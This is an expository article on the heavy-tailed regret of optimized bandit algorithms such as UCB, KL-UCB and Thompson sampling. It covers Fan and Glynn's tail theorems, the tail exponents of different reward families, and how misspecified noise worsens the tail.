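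The proof compares the probability of large regret with the probability that the worse arm's average reward is misleading. Large regret is rare, but its probability is at least some fixed power of 1/T. An average of more than (log T)^(1+γ) rewards misses its mean by ε with probability at most about exp(−c(log T)^(1+γ)) for some constant c > 0, which is smaller than any power of 1/T when T is large. The share of large-regret runs in which the worse arm's average is misleading therefore goes to zero as T grows.

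In a bad run, the algorithm records an accurate average for the worse arm and a low average from a few pulls of the best arm. These records look like those of a successful run in an environment where that arm really is worse. Fan and Glynn's proof that optimized algorithms cannot avoid heavy-tailed regret relies on this resemblance.

### How typical runs behave

In a typical run, UCB rarely pulls the worse arm, B. Suppose it has pulled B j times and both averages are accurate. A's index is then close to A's mean, so UCB pulls B again only when B's bonus exceeds the gap Δ, at about step exp(jΔ²/2). With a gap of 0.5, the step number of each pull of B is about 1.13 times that of the previous one. By step T, UCB has pulled B about 2 ln T / Δ² times, or about 111 times in a million steps.

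Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, proved that almost every run behaves this way in the long term. For normal rewards with variance 1, under both UCB and Thompson sampling, R(T)/ln T converges with probability 1 to the sum of 2/Δᵢ over the worse arms. They also proved the central limit theorem that gives the bell curve for regret.

The variation within the bell curve comes from the worse arms' rewards. With two arms, the logarithm of the step at which UCB next pulls B behaves like a random walk. Each pull of B raises it by Δ²/2 on average, with a standard deviation of Δ, and the number of pulls by step T is the number of moves the walk needs to reach ln T. If B's rewards are higher than usual, the walk rises more slowly and UCB pulls B more often. A's rewards hardly matter, because UCB has pulled A so often that its average is accurate. Moderately high regret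 is therefore usually due to unusually high rewards from B, whereas very large regret is due to unusually low rewards from A. With several worse arms, their numbers of pulls become independent as T grows.

Fan and Glynn compared this theory with a million simulated runs of 2,000 steps, using a gap of 0.3. The distributions were still skewed to the right, more so for Thompson sampling, whose regret tended to be either very low or quite high. In runs of up to 50,000 steps, the formulas predicted the mean and standard deviation of regret well for UCB but less well for Thompson sampling.

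### Why the bell curve and the heavy tail are compatible

Convergence with probability 1 describes what happens to each run if it continues forever. Every stuck run eventually recovers, and its early loss then stays fixed while ln T keeps growing. In the example with a first reward of −3, the typical regret of 4 ln T does not match the early loss of 94 until T reaches about 16 billion. The tail instead describes the share of runs that have lost a great deal by a given step T. At every such step, some runs are still stuck, though their share shrinks as T grows.

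The central limit theorem describes deviations of about √(ln T) from the centre. Runs with regret proportional to T have a probability of roughly 1/T, so they don't affect the limit, however large their losses. Even much smaller losses do not follow the bell curve. If the curve held that far out, regret would exceed twice its central value with a probability of about T^(−1/4). Salomon and Audibert (2011), in *Robustness of Anytime Bandit Policies*, summarize an earlier result for UCB with rewards between 0 and 1. In most such problems, the probability that regret exceeds a large constant times ln T falls only as a power of 1/ln T, far more slowly than any power of 1/T. The waiting-time argument gives a similarly slow decay, since a wait of order ln T has a probability of roughly one over its length.

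The tail also adds very little to expected regret, because of the slowly shrinking factor in the waiting-time estimate. If the probability of more than x pulls of B were exactly 1/x, these runs would add about ln T pulls to the average, which itself grows at that rate. With a gap of 0.5, summing the estimated chances over all n and all lengths of wait gives fewer than nine extra pulls of B on average, however long the run. Panda and Agrawal proved for a general version of KL-UCB that the algorithm underrates the best arm and pulls a worse one only a bounded number of times on average. *Regret Analysis of Retry-Based Bandits* reaches the same conclusion for its own algorithm.

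## Why the best expected regret forces a heavy tail

An algorithm cannot tell a good arm with bad early rewards from an arm that is worse, so it treats the two alike. If the arm is worse, an optimized algorithm can pull it only about log T times, because its expected regret must match the Lai-Robbins lower bound. It must therefore also abandon a good arm whose early rewards are bad enough. Fan and Glynn used this argument to prove that every optimized algorithm has heavy-tailed regret.

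### The theorem for two arms

Let A be the better of two arms, A and B, whose rewards follow normal distributions with variance 1. For any algorithm optimized for this family of rewards, Fan and Glynn's Theorem 1 gives

log P(N_B(T) > x) / log x → −1 as T → ∞,

where N_B(T) is the number of pulls of B. The convergence is uniform for x between T^γ and (1 − γ)T, for any fixed γ between 0 and 1. Regret is Δ times N_B(T), and the constant Δ makes no difference on a logarithmic scale, so the probability that regret exceeds x is also about 1/x. In particular, an optimized algorithm spends more than half of a run on the worse arm with a probability of about 1/T.

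The theorem holds for every pair of unequal means, with the environment fixed as T grows. The exponent is 1 whether the gap is 0.001 or 10. A worst-case lower bound, by contrast, needs only one bad environment, usually with a gap chosen to be hard for the given horizon, so it may not apply to the problem a user faces.

Fan and Glynn ran another simulation of KL-UCB, again with a gap of 0.1. The exponent for runs in which the worse arm got at least 80 per cent of the pulls approached 1 as T grew.

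### Weighting runs from another environment

The proof uses a change of measure, which computes the probability of an event in one environment from its probability in another. For example, a two-headed coin lands heads ten times in a row with probability 1. A fair coin is half as likely to land heads on each toss, so its probability of ten heads in a row is 1 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

Suppose that in the true environment A has a mean of 0.5 and B has a mean of 0. In the lowered environment, B is unchanged but A's mean is −a, for some positive a, so B is the better arm. The argument concerns the event that B gets more than (1 − γ)T of the pulls, which causes very high regret in the true environment but is normal in the lowered one.

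In the lowered environment, the divergence from A's distribution to one with B's mean is a²/2. An optimized algorithm therefore pulls A about

N_A(T) ≈ 2 log T / a²

times and pulls B at every other step. For large T, the event has a probability close to 1.

The next step is to compare how likely the same run is in the two environments. The probability of a run is a product with two factors for each step: the probability that the algorithm picks that arm given its records, and the probability density of the reward that follows. The first factor is the same in both environments, because the algorithm follows the same rule in each. This is true of randomized algorithms such as Thompson sampling as well. The densities of B's rewards are also the same, which leaves only A's rewards:

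P_true(event) = E_lowered[1{event} × L].

Here 1{event} is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. L is a likelihood ratio. It is the product, over all rewards from A, of the reward's density under a mean of 0.5 divided by its density under a mean of −a.

In the lowered environment, each reward from A changes log L by −(a + 0.5)²/2 on average, which is minus the divergence from A's lowered distribution to its true one. Multiplying by the number of pulls gives

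log L ≈ −(2 log T / a²) × (a + 0.5)²/2 = −((a + 0.5)/a)² log T.

The disaster therefore has a probability of at least about T^(−((a + 0.5)/a)²) in the true environment.

To make this rigorous, Fan and Glynn keep only the runs in which N_A(T)/log T and the average change in log L per pull are both within a small δ of their limits. Almost all runs in the lowered environment meet both conditions, so ignoring the rest barely weakens the bound. They then let T go to infinity and δ to 0. For other families of rewards, the same steps give the exponent KL(z, μ_A) / KL(z, μ_B), where z is A's lowered mean and μ_A and μ_B are the true means.

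### Choosing the lowered mean

The bound holds for every a, so the most informative choice is the one with the smallest exponent.

| a | Pulls of A in a million steps, 2 ln T / a² | Evidence per pull, (a + 0.5)²/2 | Exponent, ((a + 0.5)/a)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 111 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 27.6 | 1.1 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 15.1 | 1.21 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 1,275 | 1.02 |

A very low mean for A makes each of its rewards stronger evidence against the true mean of 0.5. But the algorithm also drops A after fewer such rewards, and this effect is larger, so the exponent falls towards 1 as a grows. It stays above 1 because A's true mean is always further from −a than B's mean is.

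Panda and Agrawal state the lower bound for any family of reward distributions. They explain that the ratio is always at least 1 because the Lai-Robbins bound uses the smallest divergence to any distribution whose mean is at least B's, and A's true distribution is one of these distributions. In some families, including cure-or-failure rewards, even the smallest ratio is above 1 and the tail is somewhat lighter.

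The exponent of 1 also depends on allowing A's mean to be arbitrarily low. If the algorithm's designers knew that no arm had a mean below −1, a could not exceed 1, and this argument would guarantee a probability of only T^(−2.25).

The table also shows how slow convergence to the limit is. An algorithm cannot pull A 0.011 times, so the last row does not apply to a run of a million steps. The theorem holds a fixed while T grows, and with a = 50 a single pull corresponds to a horizon of about 10^543 steps. At a million steps, a single pull corresponds to a = 5.26 and an exponent of about 1.2, which gives a probability T^(−1.2) of about 6 in 100 million. This matches the earlier rough estimate for a single very low reward, but it is about 15 times the exact normal probability because the exponent leaves out smaller factors.

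With a larger gap, the limit takes even longer to approach. The exponent depends only on the ratio of Δ to a, so a gap of 5 needs a tenfold larger a to bring the exponent down to 1.2, and then a single pull corresponds to a horizon of about 10^600 steps. At a million steps, the exponent for that gap is about 3.8, and the chance of losing the whole run is negligible. The theorem holds in every environment, but at realistic horizons the risk is mostly limited to arms whose means are fairly close relative to the noise.

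### Smaller losses, and why the tail is no heavier

The argument so far covers runs spent almost entirely on the worse arm. For a smaller x, Fan and Glynn apply it to the start of the run. If B gets more than x of the first x/(1 − γ) pulls, it has more than x pulls by step T, because the count never goes down. This happens with probability at least about 1/x, by the same bound with x/(1 − γ) in place of T. This step assumes an anytime policy, whose early choices do not depend on when the run will end.

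The other half of the theorem is much easier. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity exceeds x with a probability of at most its average divided by x. An optimized algorithm pulls B about 2 log T / Δ² times on average, so

P(N_B(T) > x) ≤ about 2 log T / (Δ²x).

When x is at least T^γ, the factor log T is negligible on a logarithmic scale and the bound is 1/x. The theorem's range starts at a power of T because the factor matters for smaller x. If x = (log T)², for example, the bound is only about 1/√x. For KL-UCB, Fan and Glynn replaced Markov's inequality with a direct analysis of the algorithm's index and extended the result down to x = (log T)^(1+γ).

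Markov's inequality implies that an algorithm with logarithmic expected regret cannot have a tail exponent below 1. An exponent κ below 1 would make expected regret grow like T^(1−κ), and the algorithm would not even be consistent. Optimized algorithms with normal rewards have a tail exponent of exactly 1 in every environment, which leaves them no margin if the noise is not as assumed.

### Where the proof needs the exact constant

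The proof uses the constant in the Lai-Robbins bound to count the pulls of A in the lowered environment. If an algorithm pulled A twice as often there, log L would double, and the guaranteed minimum probability of disaster in the true environment would fall from about 1/T to about 1/T². The exponent of 1 is therefore specific to optimized algorithms, although a weaker result of this kind holds for all consistent ones.

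The proof uses the number of pulls in a typical run, but the definition of an optimized algorithm fixes only the average number. An algorithm could have the same average with no pulls in half the runs and twice the average in the others. But a consistent algorithm must pull a worse arm at least (1 − ε) log T / KL times in nearly every run, for any ε > 0. Since the average is log T / KL, the count cannot often be much higher than that. For example, if a tenth of the runs exceeded this level by half, the average would be about 5 per cent too high. So N_A(T)/log T converges in probability to 1/KL.

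### Three or more arms

The third-best arm can take over a run only if both better arms look worse than it. The proof therefore lowers both of their means, and because the likelihood ratios multiply, the exponents add. With normal rewards, the probability that the i-th best arm gets more than x pulls is at least about x^(−(i−1)), and Fan and Glynn prove that KL-UCB attains exactly this rate. Ignoring constants, the second-best arm takes over a run of a million steps about once in a million runs, and the third-best arm about once in a trillion.

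The tail of KL-UCB's regret therefore depends only on the two best arms, whereas every suboptimal arm adds to its expected regret. Adding a hundred poor arms to a trial would raise expected regret without changing the tail exponent.

### The variance and higher moments

Since expected regret grows like log T, one might expect the average of R(T)^p to grow like (log T)^p. The heavy tail makes it far larger when p is above 1. Runs that lose at least cT, for a small constant c, contribute at least

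(cT)^p × P(R(T) > cT) ≈ T^p × 1/T = T^(p−1)

to this average. As Fan and Glynn state it, the average grows at least as fast as T^q for every q below p − 1. Setting p = 2 shows that the variance of regret grows almost as fast as T, so its standard deviation grows almost as fast as √T. Making the mean as small as possible gives no control over the variance.

With a gap of 0.5 and a million steps, UCB has an expected regret of about 55, and the bell curve for typical runs has a variance of about 442. If A's first reward is below −5.26, UCB never pulls A again and the regret is about 500,000. Under the normal distribution, the probability of this is about 4.3 in a billion. Such runs add only 0.002 to expected regret, but they add about 1,070 to the average squared regret, more than twice the bell curve's variance. With a billion steps, the bell curve's variance rises only to about 663, while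 runs with such a bad first reward add about 500,000 to the average squared regret.

This makes the variance hard to estimate by simulation. In the example with a million steps, a bad first reward ruins about one run in 230 million. A test with ten thousand runs would almost certainly include no such run, so its estimate of the variance would be far too low.

Variance can also be large for reasons that have little to do with rare disasters. In *Bandit Allocational Instability*, Chen and Lu (2026) prove that for any algorithm whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than T, worst-case regret times the worst-case standard deviation of the number of pulls an arm gets is at least of order T^(3/2). An algorithm with the best possible worst-case regret, of order √T, must therefore have a standard deviation of order T in some environment, which is the highest order possible. This happens when the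 means differ by no more than about 1/√T, so each wrong pull adds very little regret. The heavy tail comes from rare runs in which every wrong pull adds a fixed amount of regret. Chen and Lu note that removing the heavy tail also requires a much smaller increase in regret.

### Deriving the Lai-Robbins bound from the tail

If an algorithm explores as little as the Lai-Robbins bound allows, its regret must have a heavy tail. Fan and Glynn also use this argument in reverse, starting with a limit on the tail and deducing how much the algorithm must explore.

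If an algorithm is consistent, the expected number of times it pulls a worse arm grows more slowly than every positive power of T. Markov's inequality then implies that the probability of the worse arm getting more than half of the T pulls falls essentially as fast as 1/T. With K arms, the proof uses T/K pulls instead of T/2.

Now suppose that A really is the worse arm, with a mean of −1 against B's 0, and that a consistent algorithm explores too little. For some ε between 0 and 1, and at arbitrarily long horizons, it pulls A no more than (1 − ε) log T / KL(−1, 0) times with a probability of at least ε. Raise A's mean until it is just above B's, so that the divergence from A's original distribution to its new one is at most 1 + ε times KL(−1, 0). A is now the best arm. Weighting the under-explored runs by their likelihood ratio gives

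log L ≈ −(1 + ε)(1 − ε) log T = −(1 − ε²) log T.

In the environment with the raised mean, the algorithm therefore spends most of the run on B with a probability of at least about T^(−(1−ε²)). This probability falls more slowly than 1/T, which contradicts the limit on the tail. For instance, if an algorithm used only half the required pulls of A, it would spend most of the run on B with a probability of about 1/√T in environments where A is only slightly better. Its expected number of wrong pulls would then grow roughly like √T, so it would not be consistent.

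A consistent algorithm therefore pulls each worse arm at least (1 − ε) log T / KL times in nearly every run, as the proof of Theorem 1 requires. Averaging over runs then gives the Lai-Robbins bound on expected pulls. Panda and Agrawal note that Lai and Robbins's own proof also used a change of measure, but Fan and Glynn's version makes rigorous the earlier heuristic that an algorithm must explore this much to keep the probability of a disastrous run down to about 1/T.

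Their proof also shows how many pulls a smaller probability requires. Let f(T) be any function that grows more slowly than T. If the probability that an algorithm pulls a worse arm more than T/K times falls at least as fast as exp(−f(T)) in every environment, the algorithm must pull each worse arm at least about f(T)/KL times.

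## How the tail depends on the kind of reward

The argument for a tail exponent of 1 relies on lowering the best arm's mean without limit, which is impossible when each reward is a cure or a failure. In the trial of two drugs, the worst possible start for drug A is n failures in a row, which has probability 0.4ⁿ and keeps KL-UCB from choosing A again until about patient t = 2ⁿ. That probability equals t^(−1.32), because ln 0.4 / ln 0.5 = 1.32. Over a million patients, ignoring constants, about one trial in 85 million is ruined, compared with one in a million for an exponent of 1.

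### Discrimination equivalence

Fan and Glynn work with families of distributions built from a single base distribution. They get each other member by multiplying the probability of every reward r by exp(θr), for some number θ, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. A positive θ raises the mean by shifting probability towards higher rewards, and no two members have the same mean. Normal distributions with a fixed variance form such a family, and so do the distributions of cure-or-failure rewards.

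Let A be the best arm and B the second best, with means μ_A and μ_B. For any optimized algorithm, the tail exponent is at most

κ = inf KL(z, μ_A) / KL(z, μ_B), over all z below μ_B.

Here z is the lowered mean from the change of measure. The ratio compares how much evidence each reward would give against μ_A and against μ_B if A had mean z. It falls as z falls, so κ is its limit at the lowest possible mean. Fan and Glynn call a base distribution discrimination equivalent if κ = 1 for every pair of means. In that case, for a low enough z, the evidence against μ_A is only negligibly stronger, in proportion, than the evidence against μ_B.

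To find that limit, write the ratio as

1 + (KL(z, μ_A) − KL(z, μ_B)) / KL(z, μ_B).

Suppose first that rewards have a lowest possible value. The numerator then stays bounded as z approaches it, so κ = 1 exactly when KL(z, μ_B) grows without limit. In a continuous distribution it does, because rewards ever closer to the minimum are ever less likely and give ever stronger evidence. But if arm B pays the lowest reward with a positive probability p_B, even an arm that always pays it gives evidence of only −ln p_B per pull. In that case

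κ = ln p_A / ln p_B,

where p_A is the probability that arm A pays the lowest reward. The better arm pays it less often, so κ is above 1.

When rewards have no lower limit, the numerator grows in proportion to how far z is below the two means. Fan and Glynn prove that κ = 1 if the left tail is lighter than exponential, meaning that the average of exp(−cX) is finite for the reward X and every c > 0. In that case, KL(z, μ_B) grows faster than the numerator, for example as the square of the distance when rewards are normal.

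### Exponents for common rewards

The table gives the exponent for several families. Fan and Glynn work out the normal, uniform, cure-or-failure and negative exponential cases, and the other two follow from the same formulas.

| Reward | κ | Example means | κ in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, fixed variance | 1 | any | 1 |
| Continuous score from 0 to 1 (uniform base) | 1 | any | 1 |
| Exponential waiting time, longer is better | 1 | any | 1 |
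| Cure or failure | ln(1 − μ_A) / ln(1 − μ_B) | 0.60 and 0.50 | 1.32 |
| Poisson count | μ_A / μ_B | 12 and 10 | 1.2 |
| Minus an exponential waiting time | μ_B / μ_A | −10 and −12 | 1.2 |

Negative exponential rewards show why the shape of the left tail matters. Suppose an algorithm chooses between two network routes whose delays are exponentially distributed with means of 10 and 12 seconds, and the reward is minus the delay. A very long delay of w seconds gives evidence of about w/10 against the faster route's distribution and w/12 against the slower one's, a ratio of 1.2 however large w is. With normal rewards, a fixed gap between the means matters less and less as the reward gets lower.

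For cure-or-failure rewards, the exponent depends on the success rates as well as the gap between them. Rates of 99 and 98 per cent give an exponent of 1.18, while rates of 2 and 1 per cent, which have the same gap, give 2.01. If 2 per cent of viewers click on one advert and 1 per cent on another, KL-UCB drops the better advert for a million steps only after about 1,375 viewers in a row fail to click on it, which has roughly a one in a trillion chance of happening. The run has to be this long because, when clicks are rare, one missing click is very weak evidence against an advert.

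The difference between continuous and discrete rewards is smaller in practice than in the theorem. Suppose the doctors give each patient a continuous score between 0 and 1, from the family with a uniform base, and the drugs' average scores are 0.6 and 0.5. A single score below about 0.0000004 then stops KL-UCB from choosing drug A for a million steps, and the chance of this is about 1 in 5 million. If the scores can take only the 101 values 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, the exponent rises from 1 to about 1.14. Three scores of 0 in a row then have the same effect, with a chance of about 1 in 7.5 million, so the risks over a million steps are similar despite the different exponents.

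### Nearly equal means

As the means of A and B approach each other, κ approaches 1 in every family. With cure-or-failure rewards and a best arm that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, κ is 1.41 if the second arm succeeds 68 per cent of the time, 1.26 at 72 per cent and 1.13 at 76 per cent. When the means are close, the two arms fail almost equally often, so a run of failures is almost equally strong evidence against either success rate.

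Fan and Glynn state in Corollary 1 that for any optimized algorithm and any ε > 0, the exponent is at most 1 + ε whenever the gap between the two best arms is small enough. This is weaker than their result for discrimination-equivalent families, where the exponent is 1 at every gap. Even so, no family of this kind protects an optimized algorithm in all environments. A smaller gap does reduce the regret from each wrong pull. Over a million steps, the exponents imply that a lost run is about 50 times as likely at a gap of 0.04 as at a gap of 0.12, but its regret is a third as large.

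### KL-UCB matches the lower bound

So far κ is only an upper limit on the exponent. Markov's inequality shows that the exponent is at least 1, so it equals 1 when κ = 1, but for cure-or-failure rewards it could still lie anywhere from 1 to κ. Fan and Glynn's Theorem 2 shows that it equals κ for KL-UCB. In every family of this kind, the probability that B gets more than x pulls falls as x^(−κ) on a logarithmic scale, for x between (log T)^(1+γ) and (1 − γ)T.

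The proof looks at what must happen after B's x-th pull. KL-UCB pulls B again only if B's index is at least as high as A's, and by then B's bonus is almost zero. Either B's average is still too high after x pulls, which has a probability exponentially small in x, or A's index has fallen to about μ_B. Suppose A has had n pulls at that point, with an average of y. Since the step number is above x, A's index can be that low only if

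n KL(y, μ_B) ≥ ln x.

The chance of an average as low as y is at most exp(−n KL(y, μ_A)). By the definition of κ, KL(y, μ_A) is at least κ times KL(y, μ_B), so this chance is at most x^(−κ). Summing over the possible values of n multiplies the bound by a factor of order ln x, because larger values of n contribute almost nothing, and this factor does not change the exponent.

With more arms, the exponents add, as they do for normal rewards. For the i-th best arm, the total is

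Σ inf KL(z, μⱼ) / KL(z, μᵢ), summed over the arms j that are better than i.

If we add a drug C that cures 40 per cent of patients, the probability that it takes over the trial has an exponent of ln 0.4 / ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 / ln 0.6 = 3.15. Ignoring constants, this happens about once in 10¹⁹ trials of a million patients. The exponent for total regret therefore stays at 1.32, the value for A and B alone.

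Drug C matters much more for expected regret, because KL-UCB has to gather evidence against it in almost every run. By the Lai-Robbins formula, about 170 patients get drug C, which adds about 34 to the expected regret of 68 from drug B.

Fan and Glynn checked the predicted exponents by simulating KL-UCB on two arms, each of which produced either a cure or a failure. The worse arm had a 40 per cent chance of a cure in every simulation.

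| Best arm's success rate | Steps | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 47.5% | 10,000 | 1.26 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 1.36 |
| 52.5% | 3,400 | 1.46 |

They measured the exponent for values of x between 5 and 95 per cent of the run, and it approached the prediction in each case. In all three settings, the probability of a lost run under the formula is between 7 and 10 in a million. An exponent of 1 would make a lost run about 20 times as likely in the runs of 5,000 steps, so the simulations clearly distinguish the predicted exponent from 1. They are a much weaker test of constant factors, since doubling the probability would change the measured exponent by only about 0.08.

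### Rewards that follow no simple formula

In the families above, the mean determines the whole distribution. This is rarely true of real rewards. For example, two treatments with the same average result can differ greatly in how often they fail completely. Panda and Agrawal therefore study nonparametric classes, such as all distributions on a given interval.

For such a class, the Lai-Robbins bound uses the smallest KL divergence from a distribution ν to any member with a mean of at least x, written KL_inf(ν, x). If the class contained every distribution, one could mix ν with a 0.1 per cent chance of a reward of 1,000, which would raise the mean by about 1 but add only about 0.001 to the divergence. A rarer, larger reward would add even less, so KL_inf would be zero and no consistent algorithm could have logarithmic expected regret. Gupta, Sethi and Agrawal (2026), in *Reliable Scale-Free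 Bandits via Empirical Likelihood*, accept slightly more than logarithmic regret. Their algorithm keeps returning to every arm on a schedule, and the tail of its regret falls faster than any power law for all rewards with exponentially light tails, even if their scale is unknown.

Panda and Agrawal keep logarithmic regret and restrict the class. Their algorithm generalizes KL_inf-UCB, which Agrawal and colleagues designed for heavy-tailed rewards. At step t, for an arm with n pulls, it considers every distribution in the class whose divergence from the observed rewards is at most

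(ln t + 2 ln ln t + g(n)) / n,

where the divergence runs from the observed rewards to the candidate and g(n) = C₁ ln(1 + n) + C₂ for constants that depend on the class. The arm's index is the highest mean among these distributions. Computing it can be slow, so Agrawal and colleagues updated it only between batches of pulls, at some cost in regret. Panda and Agrawal analyse the version that updates it at every step and prove that it attains the best possible expected regret.

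They make two assumptions about the class. Write ν̂ₙ for the observed distribution of n rewards from an arm with mean μ. The first assumption is

P(n KL_inf(ν̂ₙ, μ) − g(n) ≥ x for some n) ≤ exp(−x).

One assumption is that an arm's rewards rarely give strong evidence against its own true mean, however often one checks. This keeps the algorithm from underrating the best arm too often. The other assumption limits overrating. It requires the evidence that an arm's mean is below some higher value to approach its long-run rate quickly. After n rewards, the probability that the evidence falls short of this rate by d must be at most exp(−cnd²), for small d and some constant c > 0. Both assumptions hold for distributions on a known interval, and for distributions where the average of |X|^(1+ε) stays below a known bound for some ε > 0. The second class includes rewards with quite heavy tails.

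Under these assumptions, Panda and Agrawal prove that the exponent for the i-th best arm is at least i − 1. Markov's inequality already gives this for the second-best arm when x is large. Their proof extends the result to losses as small as (log T)^(1+γ) and shows that the tails are much lighter for the third-best arm and below.

If the class is discrimination equivalent, the lower bound on the tail gives the same exponents, so the result is exact. Neither the class of distributions between 0 and 1 nor the class in which the average of X² is at most 1 is discrimination equivalent. Both contain, for example, an arm A that always pays 1 and an arm B that pays 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A single reward other than 1 rules out arm A, so the divergence from any distribution with a lower mean to A's is infinite, while KL_inf stays finite. Their ratio is therefore infinite, which makes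 sense because arm A cannot have a bad start. This pair is enough to show that the classes are not discrimination equivalent, but it does not determine the exponent for other arms in them. Panda and Agrawal know of no discrimination-equivalent class beyond Fan and Glynn's examples.

### Exact exponents for a finite list of rewards

When rewards can take only a known, finite set of values, Panda and Agrawal prove that the upper and lower bounds agree. The exponent for the second-best arm is then the smallest value of

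KL(ν̃, ν_A) / KL_inf(ν̃, μ_B)

over all distributions ν̃ on those values with a mean below μ_B, where ν_A is arm A's true distribution. Arm B enters only through its mean, whereas the whole distribution of arm A matters.

Suppose the trial scores a failure as 0, a partial recovery as 0.5 and a cure as 1. Drug A gives these results with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, so its mean is still 0.6, and drug B's mean is 0.5. The most likely disastrous start now has about 60 per cent failures, 40 per cent partial recoveries and no cures, instead of failures alone. Per patient, this start gives evidence of 0.659 against A's true distribution and 0.416 against any mean of 0.5 or more, and the exponent is the ratio of the two, 1.58. With failures alone, the ratio would be 2.32. Drugs with the same means but only cures and failures have an exponent of 1.32, so partial recoveries make a lost trial rarer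 here.

The proof relies on Sanov's theorem, which bounds the chance that the observed frequencies of n rewards fall in a given closed set. If each reward can take s possible values, this chance is at most (n + 1)^s exp(−nD), where D is the smallest divergence from any distribution in the set to the true one. Only values of n up to order ln x matter, so the factor (n + 1)^s grows at most as a power of ln x and does not affect the exponent. This finite-sample bound is not available for continuous rewards.

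For the general classes, the exponent for the second-best arm is known only to lie between 1 and the infimum of the same ratio over the whole class. Part of this gap comes from a simplification in the proof that the exponent is at least 1. A run is lost only if A's index falls to about B's mean, but Panda and Agrawal bound the chance that it falls below A's own mean, which is a smaller and more likely error. For the original two drugs, this gives an exponent of at least 1, although the true value is 1.32.

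Less is known about other optimized algorithms. The lower bound on the tail applies to Thompson sampling with cure-or-failure rewards, so the algorithm's tail exponent for the two drugs is at most 1.32. Markov's inequality implies that the exponent is at least 1. Fan and Glynn regard their result for KL-UCB as strong evidence that the lower bound is exact more generally, but they prove exactness only for KL-UCB.

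## What happens when the noise is not as assumed

The exponents given so far hold when rewards come from the family the algorithm was designed for. Real noise may be larger, more skewed or more persistent, a mismatch called misspecification. Optimized algorithms have little protection against it. For normal rewards, their tail exponent is exactly 1 even when every assumption is right, and if misspecification lowers it to any κ below 1, expected regret grows like T^(1−κ). Fan and Glynn therefore describe these algorithms as only just consistent.

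### Too small a variance

Suppose UCB assumes normal rewards with variance σ², but the true variance is σ₀². After n pulls that leave the best arm's average a distance a below the second arm's mean, UCB returns to the best arm at about step

t = exp(na²/(2σ²)),

which depends on the assumed variance. The chance of such a start is about exp(−n(a + Δ)²/(2σ₀²)), which depends on the true one. Combining the two gives a chance of about

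t^(−(σ²/σ₀²)((a + Δ)/a)²),

and as a grows the exponent approaches σ²/σ₀². Fan and Glynn prove in Corollary 2 that this is the exact tail exponent for two normal arms, whatever the gap. It also holds for Thompson sampling with normal priors.

If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the exponent is 1/2 and expected regret grows about as fast as √T instead of log T. For example, with a gap of 0.5 and an assumed variance of 1, a single bad first reward keeps UCB away from the best arm for the whole run in about one in 43,000 runs of a million steps. If the assumed variance were correct, this would happen in about one in 230 million. With the doubled variance, these runs alone add about 12 to expected regret. Over a billion steps, such runs add about 230, far more than the regret of 83 in a typical run.

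Fan and Glynn show that in almost every run, the number of times KL-UCB pulls a worse arm depends in the long term only on the arms' means and the assumed family of distributions, not on the actual noise. A tester who looked at a few hundred runs of a million steps each would therefore probably see nothing wrong.

Slightly underestimating the variance does much less harm. If the true variance is 10 per cent above the assumed one, the exponent is 0.91 and the extra regret grows like T^0.09. Ignoring constants, that overtakes ln T only after about 5 × 10¹⁷ steps. Even the slightest underestimate destroys consistency, as Fan and Glynn say, but consistency describes behaviour as T goes to infinity, and no real trial would last long enough for the difference to appear.

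### The right variance but the wrong shape

For independent rewards of any kind, Fan and Glynn give the exponent of KL-UCB with two arms as

inf KL_true(z, μ_A) / KL_assumed(z, μ_B), over z below μ_B.

The numerator measures how unlikely a bad start for the best arm is, using the family built from that arm's true distribution. The denominator measures how strongly the algorithm counts such a start as evidence against the arm. Among the true reward distributions, only the best arm's distribution and the second arm's mean affect the tail exponent, so it stays the same if the second arm's rewards are noisier than assumed.

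The formula also shows that a correct variance is not enough. Suppose two treatments cure 99 and 98 per cent of patients, and UCB treats the results as normally distributed with the better treatment's exact variance, 0.0099. If the first patient on the better treatment is not cured, its average is 0, and even after a million steps its bonus is only 0.52. UCB therefore never tries it again. This happens in 1 per cent of runs, and the formula gives an exponent of about 0.1. With a variance of 1/4, which is safe for any rewards between 0 and 1, UCB would try the better treatment again within about 25 steps.

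### Rewards that are correlated over time

Bandit algorithms usually treat the rewards from an arm as independent. Fan and Glynn study rewards that follow an AR(1) process, in which each reward is a constant plus β times the arm's previous reward plus fresh normal noise. With β between 0 and 1, a low reward tends to follow another low one.

Suppose the algorithm assumes the correct variance for a single reward. The average of many correlated rewards still varies more than it expects from independent ones. In the long run, n such rewards are only as informative as n(1 − β)/(1 + β) independent ones, so bad luck lasts longer. Fan and Glynn's Corollary 3 accordingly limits the tail exponent to at most

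(1 − β)/(1 + β).

At β = 0.5 this is 1/3, and expected regret grows at least about as fast as T^(2/3).

Correlation between rewards also changes the most likely cause of a disastrous start. When rewards are independent and normal, the most likely cause is a single very low reward. A single reward from the AR(1) process is no more likely to be very low, but several moderately low rewards in a row are much more likely. With a gap of 0.5 and β = 0.5, if the best arm's first eight rewards averaged 1.86 below the second arm's mean, the algorithm would not play the best arm again in a run of a million steps. The chance of this is about 1 in 80,000, compared with about 1 in 80 billion if the rewards were independent.

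The table assumes that the algorithm was designed for independent normal rewards with variance 1.

| True rewards | Tail exponent | Growth of expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 1 | 1 | log T |
| Independent, variance 1.1 | 0.91 | about T^0.09 |
| Independent, variance 2 | 0.50 | about T^0.50 |
| Independent, variance 4 | 0.25 | about T^0.75 |
| Variance 1, β = 0.1 | at most 0.82 | at least about T^0.18 |
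| Variance 1, β = 0.5 | at most 0.33 | at least about T^0.67 |

Fan and Glynn simulated both kinds of error. KL-UCB's regret tail was heavier than a truncated Cauchy tail when the algorithm assumed too low a variance, and also when it assumed the right variance but the rewards were correlated. For correlated rewards, the theory gives only an upper limit on the exponent, but the simulations suggest that the exponent equals this limit.

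Rewards that are either cures or failures leave a little more room for error, because their exponent is above 1 when the assumptions are right. Fan and Glynn calculated exponents for rewards that follow a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a cure depends on whether the arm's previous pull produced a cure. At a gap of 0.12, the exponent falls from 1.41 for independent rewards to 0.61 for the most strongly correlated rewards in their table.

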